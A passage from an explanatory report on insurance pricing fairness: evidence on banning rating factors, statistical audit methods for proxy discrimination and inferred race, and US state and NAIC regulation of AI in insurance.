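One explanation is the threshold that Hansen and colleagues proved in 2026. If expected claims are related to group membership, a score that closely tracks those claims has to differ between groups. But the agency worked with the credit data and methods of its time, so its failure does not show that the scores it tested were at that threshold. Different inputs, such as driving data, might predict the same claims with smaller differences between groups.

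Later evidence on credit scores comes from Washington State's temporary ban on using credit information, which let researchers compare affected customers with unaffected ones. Joshua Blonz and colleagues found that the relationship between homeowners' credit scores and their premiums became considerably weaker during the ban, so insurers did not fully rebuild the factor from other data. The finding is about prices, but the weaker relationship means more mispricing if credit scores do predict claims.

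### Whether low-risk customers leave

Insurers often warn that banning a rating factor will drive away low-risk customers. The clearest support comes from markets where those customers have an alternative. In Germany, some people can choose between statutory health insurance, which never priced by sex, and private health insurance, which did so until the unisex rule took effect in December 2012. Shan Huang and Martin Salm (2020) found that women's likelihood of switching from statutory to private insurance then rose relative to men's. Because women have higher health costs on average, this made private insurers' customers more expensive to cover. The ban did not affect the difference between men's and women's likelihood of switching back to statutory insurance.

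In 1993, New York stopped health insurers from varying premiums by age or health in the individual and small-group markets. Thomas Buchmueller and John DiNardo (2002) compared the state with Pennsylvania and Connecticut and found no evidence that the reform reduced the share of people with insurance, a less dramatic result than the theory suggests. But the reform apparently led people to move into health maintenance organisations, which restrict the choice of doctors. Customers may thus respond to a ban by choosing a different kind of policy, which a count of the insured would not show.

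Maliar and Salanié tested whether drivers who buy more motor cover are worse risks than the insurer's data indicate. If drivers know more about their own risk than the insurer does, those who expect accidents should be more likely to buy comprehensive cover. But in the raw data, drivers with comprehensive cover were less likely to have had an at-fault claim (5.7%) than those with liability cover only (7.6%).

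The raw comparison mixes different kinds of drivers, so the test controls for their characteristics. Suppose that, among drivers with the same characteristics, 40% buy comprehensive cover and 7% have an at-fault claim. If the two are unrelated, 2.8% should have both. Maliar and Salanié used their network to estimate how far the actual share differs from such a benchmark. When they divided the drivers into twelve groups by the age of the car, the 95% confidence interval for the group averages ran from −0.26 to +0.12 percentage points. In the example, the share with both would lie between about 2.5% and 2.9%. Random forests and boosted trees led to similar conclusions.

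This is good evidence that hidden information played little part in these drivers' choice of cover, but it doesn't establish that a ban would be harmless. New drivers have had little time to learn how risky they are, and the insurers in 1989 could use all eight groups of variables, including sex. A ban creates a new kind of hidden information, since customers know their sex and can compare the price with what people like them used to pay. The test can't show whether customers would act on that information.

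Overcharged drivers have fewer ways to respond where cover is compulsory and a ban applies to every insurer. They can still drop comprehensive cover, drive without insurance or give up the car. Dropping comprehensive cover is the most realistic option for owners of old cars, who are already less likely to buy it.

Compulsory cover does not protect an insurer that gives up a rating factor while its competitors keep it. The French comparison of six models included a simulated market for compulsory liability cover, in which every customer chose the cheaper of two insurers. Both insurers used the same data, but one priced with a GLM and the other with boosted trees. When both multiplied claim frequency by severity, the insurer with boosted trees collected about €2.7 million in premiums and the other about €2.1 million, while their claims were similar. In the same comparison for comprehensive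 cover, neither had a clear advantage. An insurer that voluntarily removes a useful factor is in a similar position to the one with the GLM.

How an insurer removes the factor may also matter. Boonen and colleagues sorted customers by how far a fairness-adjusted price was above or below the price with sex simply deleted, then looked at their actual claims. With GLMs, the adjusted prices tended to be lower for customers with lower claims. With boosted trees, they tended to be lower for customers with higher claims, so an insurer charging them would attract those customers from competitors that only delete sex. No customer in the study changed insurer, so it measures the incentive to switch but not how many would.

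## Checking whether a restricted model complies

A supervisor, an outside auditor or a journalist can check four things to find out whether an insurer obeys an input restriction. Each check can miss a violation that another would find.

| What the auditor checks | How | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The list of inputs | Compare the model's columns with the permitted factors | Proxy effects, and facts inside a bought-in score |
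| The origin of each input | Trace every column to raw data, a formula or a vendor | Proxy effects of inputs with a clean origin |
| The model's behaviour | Change one input at a time and record the price | Inferences from other inputs, and models designed to look neutral |
| The prices of different groups | Compare averages, with and without allowing for accepted factors | The reason for a gap |

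### Input lists and bought-in scores

The input list is the easiest to check. A network's first table of weights has one column for each input, so an auditor with the model file can count the columns and match them to the filed list. The auditor should also run some recent quotes through the filed model to confirm that the insurer uses it. In the first two-car example, the auditor would find one permitted input, the type of car, and no violation, even though the whole price difference of 60 between the cars is a proxy effect.

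A score from an outside vendor counts as one input, no matter how many variables the vendor used to calculate it. Suppose an insurer removes sex, marital status and credit history from a model with 20 inputs, then adds a vendor's household score calculated from 40 variables. The model now has only 18 inputs, but the price can depend on 57 variables, possibly including the three that the insurer removed.

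If a model uses a vendor's score, the auditor needs the vendor's list of variables and the outcome that the vendor trained the score to predict. A score trained on claims estimates risk, but one trained on renewals estimates how likely a customer is to stay, so it could bring price optimisation into a model that appears to contain only risk factors.

If the vendor refuses to answer, the auditor can still test the score by trying to predict the protected attribute from it. Huang and Hooker describe this approach for permitted variables in general, but note that it shows only that the variables could act as proxies, not how much they affect prices. In the two-car portfolio, the auditor could correctly predict the group of 80% of customers from the type of car, even if both groups had the same claims.

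### Testing the model's behaviour

The simplest test is to change only a customer's recorded sex or ethnicity and see whether the price changes. A model that doesn't use the attribute passes automatically, so this test can't detect a proxy effect.

An insurer can manipulate partial dependence plots. In 2024, Xi Xin, Giles Hooker and Fei Huang showed, using data that included car insurance claims, that someone can alter a discriminatory model so that its plots look neutral while nearly all its predictions stay the same. A supervisor should therefore not rely on plots the insurer supplies. Prices for real customers are better evidence, because most customers would still pay the discriminatory price after such a change.

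The auditor needs the final prices as well as the output of the claims model. In the Allstate filing, for instance, the individual prices showed which customers would get a discount.

### Comparing groups after allowing for accepted factors

A simple comparison of average prices mixes discrimination with real differences in risk. Regression can separate them to some extent. The auditor chooses the factors that may legitimately explain a price difference, collects prices for a representative sample of customers, and fits this equation:

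price = a + β × group + γ × accepted factors

The variable group is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient β is the average price difference between members and non-members with the same accepted factors. Huang and Hooker use the term conditional demographic parity for the requirement that β be zero or close to it.

The result depends heavily on which factors the auditor accepts. In the two-car portfolio, customers with d = 1 pay 36 more on average, so β is 36 without any accepted factors. If the auditor accepts the type of car, β is 0, because everyone with the same car pays the same price. An insurer that can put all its inputs on the accepted list will pass, or come close, however well those inputs predict membership in the protected group.

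The auditor also has to allow for sampling error. A conventional significance test asks whether β could be zero, which makes the verdict depend on the size of the sample. Huang and Hooker recommend equivalence testing, in which the insurer passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within a tolerance set in advance. Suppose the tolerance is 5% of the average premium:

| Estimated gap | 90% confidence interval | Significance test | Equivalence test |
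|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% to 3% | Gap detected | Pass |
| 4% | −3% to 11% | No gap detected | Insufficient information |
| 9% | 7% to 11% | Gap detected | Fail |

The second insurer would pass a significance test because the auditor collected too little data. Equivalence testing requires the auditor to collect more, and the number of quotes needed depends on how close the true gap is to the tolerance. If a pilot sample of 500 quotes estimates the gap with a standard error of 2 percentage points, Huang and Hooker's formula gives about 1,400 quotes for an 80% chance of passing an insurer whose true gap is 2%. If the true gap is 4%, the auditor needs about 12,400 quotes.

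### Measuring how far a coefficient shifts

The other regression test looks for proxies directly. The auditor fits two equations, where W is the suspected proxy:

outcome = a + φ × W + γ × accepted factors

outcome = a′ + φ′ × W + κ × group + γ′ × accepted factors

If W is a proxy for the protected attribute in the first equation, it no longer is in the second, which includes the attribute itself. The shift φ − φ′ measures how much of W's apparent effect came from the attribute, so a shift of zero means W was not a proxy for it.

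The choice of outcome matters. The next table applies the test to the two-car portfolio, where W is 1 for a small car.

| Outcome | Small-car coefficient without d | With d | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, when the car has no effect of its own | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Claims, when large cars cost 40 more to repair | 20 | −40 | 60 |
| Price with d deleted, when the car has no effect of its own | 60 | 60 | 0 |

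The test detects the proxy effect of 60 in both versions when claims are the outcome, and it doesn't count the real repair cost as part of that effect. It detects no effect when the price is the outcome, because the type of car already explains the price completely and leaves nothing for d to explain. A test on prices shows a shift only if the auditor's equation doesn't fully reproduce the insurer's formula, for instance because the auditor lacks one of its inputs.

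In 2007, the US Federal Trade Commission applied the same logic to credit scores, using claims costs. A draft rule in Colorado instead uses premiums and approval decisions, so it does not avoid the problem.

### Thirty-four insurers in Illinois

In May 2026, Huang and Hooker applied both tests to car insurance quotes that the news organisation ProPublica had published in 2017. The data contain the annual liability premium that each of 34 Illinois insurers quoted in each of 923 postal areas. Every quote was for the same customer, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents, driving a 2016 Toyota Camry. In 104 of the areas, at least half the population was not white. The average premium there was $482, 35% more than the $356 average elsewhere, while the state's measure of claims costs was only 12% higher.

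The parity test controlled for this risk measure and for whether the area was in Chicago. Because the equation used the logarithm of the premium, e^β is the ratio of the price in minority areas to the price in comparable white areas. For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, β was 0.356, so the ratio was e^0.356 = 1.43, or $158 more on the average premium of $370.

All 34 insurers failed, but the result depends on the tolerance. Huang and Hooker required the gap to be no larger than $18.51, or 5% of the average premium, and the price ratio to be between 0.80 and 1.25. Half the insurers would have passed if the ratio had been the only test.

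The suspected proxy in the proxy test was the risk measure itself. The test flagged an insurer if adding the minority indicator changed the risk coefficient by a statistically significant amount and by more than 10%. Huang and Hooker chose the 10% limit themselves.

| Insurer | Extra premium in minority areas | Price ratio | Shift in the risk coefficient | Flagged as a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
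| Metropolitan Property and Casualty | $158 | 1.43 | 12.5% | Yes |
| Farmers Automobile | $127 | 1.34 | 22.2% | Yes |
| State Farm Mutual | $92 | 1.25 | Under 10% | No |
| USAA Casualty | $35 | 1.10 | 11.5% | Yes |
| Garrison | $34 | 1.09 | 7.8% | No |

The study's statistical contribution is a correction to the standard errors. An insurer's formula gives the same customer the same price every time, so whatever the auditor's equation fails to explain only reflects the difference between the equation and that formula. The usual method for computing standard errors treats this difference as random noise. In the parity test, the corrected standard errors were between 0.69 and 1.78 times the usual ones, but the correction did not change which insurers had a significant gap.

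The correction had a much larger effect on the proxy test. The variance of a shift is:

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 × Cov(φ, φ′)

According to Huang and Hooker, standard practice omits the last term, as if the two estimates came from separate samples. Both come from the same prices, so they move together and the term is large. Including it cut Metropolitan's standard error from 0.0245 to 0.0021. Across all insurers, it raised the number of significant shifts from zero to all 34, of which 16 also exceeded the 10% limit.

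This is a convincing argument for the corrected formula, but the 16 flags are weak evidence that insurers use risk as a proxy for race. Algebraically, the shift equals the group gap β multiplied by a number measuring how closely the minority indicator follows the risk measure. That number is the same for every insurer here because they all quoted in the same 923 areas. The shift is about 0.09 times β at Metropolitan, Farmers and Garrison. The proxy test therefore mostly repeats the parity test. It flags USAA Casualty but not State Farm, which has a much larger gap, because the 10% limit is relative to the original risk coefficient, and that coefficient is smaller for USAA Casualty.

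The gaps may also have other explanations. The risk measure was compiled state-wide for 2012–2014 rather than from each insurer's own experience, and the insurance industry objected to it for this reason. The equation also leaves out legitimate factors that may differ between areas. A supervisor with access to individual policies and claims could resolve much of this uncertainty, but usually lacks data on customers' ethnicity.

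### Inferring race from a name and address

American auditors often estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, or BIFSG. It combines census figures on surnames, first names and places of residence:

P(race | surname, first name, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(area | race)

The sign ∝ means that the results for all races must still be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 60% to group B, and the first name is equally common in both. The customer's area is home to 0.3% of all members of group A and 0.1% of group B. The two products are 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the customer has a 67% probability of belonging to group A. For a customer with the same name in an area where the two percentages are reversed, that probability would be 18%.

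The method assumes that, within each race, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. This isn't quite true, because relatives with the same surname often live near each other. The auditor then usually gives each customer the label with the highest probability and runs the regression as if the labels were correct.

In their March 2026 study *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang examined the consequences for an audit. They selected 1.85 million licensed drivers in 100 postal areas from North Carolina's voter register, which records names, addresses and self-reported race. They assigned each driver the average car insurance premium that a comparison website showed for that person's area, age group and sex.

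BIFSG labelled 81% of all voters correctly, but only 65% of Black voters. It labelled 32% of Black voters as White. Of the people it labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were White. The next table shows how many more dollars per month each group paid than White voters.

| Group | With self-reported race | Expected from mislabelling alone | With inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
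| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

The middle column isolates the effect of mixing the groups by assuming that everyone pays their actual group's average. The people labelled Black include many White voters, so on average they would pay $2.08 more than actual White voters. The people labelled White include 140,072 Black voters and would pay $0.37 more than actual White voters. The apparent gap would therefore be $2.08 − $0.37 = $1.71, which is 36% smaller than the true gap.

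With actual premiums, the measured gap for Black voters was instead 29% too large. The likely reason is that labelling errors and premiums both depend on neighbourhood. BIFSG tends to label people as members of the group that dominates their neighbourhood. A White driver in a mostly Black area is therefore more likely to be mislabelled, and also pays that area's premium, so the label partly measures where someone lives. Xin and colleagues found that labelling errors were still correlated with unexplained premium differences after they controlled for each area's racial composition, income, poverty and unemployment.

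These distortions can change whether prices pass a compliance check. After controlling for age, sex and the area's economic conditions, the researchers estimated that Black voters paid $1.74 more per month when they used self-reported race and $2.27 more when they used inferred race. A supervisor with a limit of $2 would therefore pass the prices using self-reported race but fail them using inferred race. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the two sets of labels gave results within about 5% of each other.

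The premiums in this study vary only by area, age and sex, so geographical errors may matter more than they would in an insurer's own data. Even so, the study is strong evidence that high overall accuracy doesn't make inferred race safe to use in a regression. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such tests as a diagnostic tool and mention, as an alternative, trusted intermediaries that hold real demographic data.

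### Colorado and New York

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, enacted in 2021, forbids insurers from using external consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in a way that unfairly discriminates. The protected classes include race, religion, sex, disability and gender identity, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Prepares to Regulate AI and Big Data in Insurance*. The law also makes insurers responsible for testing their own systems.

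In September 2023, the state's insurance division published a draft testing rule for life insurance. Xin and colleagues and Huang and Hooker describe its procedure, which insurers would carry out every year:

1. Infer each applicant's race or ethnicity with BIFSG.
2. Regress approval decisions and premiums on race, allowing for policy type, amount of cover, age, sex and tobacco use.
3. If a difference is statistically significant, check whether it exceeds 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% of the average premium.
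4. If it does, use the coefficient-shift test to find the external variables that contribute to it.

The draft sensibly leaves the search for causes until after a gap that matters is found. However, step 3 lets an insurer with few applicants pass despite a large gap, and a weakness of step 4 is that it uses prices as the outcome.

In June 2024, the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, proposed an alternative with more freedom to choose the control variables. It would also control for the output of the insurer's model, so it would look only for differences that this output does not already contain. This would not work for a pricing model. In the two-car example, the model's output is the price, so controlling for it leaves no gap to find. In 2026, both research papers still called the state's 2023 rule a draft.

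New York gives insurers more discretion. Its Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 (July 2024) encourages them to measure whether prices or underwriting decisions have disproportionate adverse effects on protected classes, but prescribes no statistical method. Insurers may use the data on protected classes they already have or data "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies", and the state does not expect them to collect more for this purpose. Two insurers with the same prices could therefore reach different conclusions, depending on which protected-class labels they use and which factors they accept.

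### The NAIC's reviews and other state initiatives

Most American supervisors do not run regressions like these. In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, in which it stresses that insurers should test their systems for errors, bias and potential unfair discrimination. The NAIC lists Alaska, Arkansas and Delaware among the states that have adopted it. Connecticut issued its own version in February 2024 (Connecticut Insurance Department, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*, 2024).

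The NAIC also reviews rating models at no charge for states that ask for help. Its staff give the state technical reports and store them in a shared database for regulators in participating states. According to a draft manual from June 2025, the NAIC gives priority to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors that operate in at least ten states. Several states can use one review of a vendor's model, which makes this an efficient way to examine scores that insurers buy.

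The staff do not test whether a model's variables correlate with unlawful characteristics or have a disparate impact, and they do not recommend that a state accept or reject a model. The state has to run those tests and make that decision itself. The reports are confidential, so customers and researchers can't use them to check whether a model complies. When the NAIC wrote the draft, its checklist of required documents covered only GLMs, and the NAIC had yet to add lists for other models.

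A separate NAIC programme evaluates how insurers use AI. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reports that in late 2025 the programme's working group reviewed a second draft of the evaluation tool line by line, while trade associations from across the industry sent a joint letter calling for a voluntary pilot. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* described regulators as making AI governance a subject of examinations. In September 2026, the NAIC expanded the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. The expansion makes the pilot more relevant to pricing, since neural networks and boosted trees are both forms of machine learning.

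In December 2026, Connecticut proposed going further by requiring insurers to test AI in underwriting and claims on an ongoing basis and to have a way to halt unauthorised actions by AI systems (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Repeated testing suits pricing networks because refitting one can create a proxy effect that an earlier test could not have found. The proposal would help here only if underwriting includes setting the price.

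In November 2026, California's insurance department sent insurers a survey about their AI systems, governance and vendors, with answers due on 30 December. A public workshop on 15 December will cover topics including insurers' responsibility for technology they buy from others (Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026)). The department will then decide whether to add safeguards or guidance. California's list of permitted factors already gives it strong control over the inputs to motor insurance pricing, but not over those factors' proxy effects.

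### Do fewer inputs make an audit easier?

Fewer inputs make the first two checks easier. The auditor has fewer columns to trace and fewer vendors to question, and the insurer has less to document. Tests of the model's behaviour can also be more thorough, because with only five factors an auditor can check the whole price table instead of relying on plots or samples.

Restricting a model's inputs also reduces false alarms in an audit. If an auditor tests 40 harmless inputs for proxy effects at the 5% level, about two will look suspicious by chance. With ten harmless inputs, only about 40% of audits would produce any false alarm, if the tests are independent. Huang and Hooker recommend correcting for multiple tests when an audit covers several variables at one company, but the correction makes real proxy effects harder to detect.

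These advantages apply to the model's inputs, not to the auditor's data. In the two-car portfolio, small cars cost 60 more to insure on average, so the tariff looks justified to an auditor who has the claims but not the protected attribute d. The auditor can detect the proxy effect only by making comparisons within each group, which requires d.

Deleting ordinary risk factors from the records can also limit an audit. In the mileage example, a model without mileage uses the type of car as a substitute. If the insurer no longer records mileage, the auditor can still use the protected data to detect the proxy effect, but can't find out that adding mileage to the model would remove it.

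An insurer can avoid most of this conflict by using a short list of inputs for pricing and a longer one for audits. The audit file could hold the protected attribute, the risk factors removed from the pricing model and the claims. The pricing team would have no access to the file, and a trusted third party could keep it instead of the insurer. The privacy objections to collecting protected data still apply, and the file helps customers only if someone uses it. But if the insurer deletes the data altogether, an auditor has to infer which group each customer belongs to, and if the insurer also deletes names and addresses, the auditor cannot compare groups at all.
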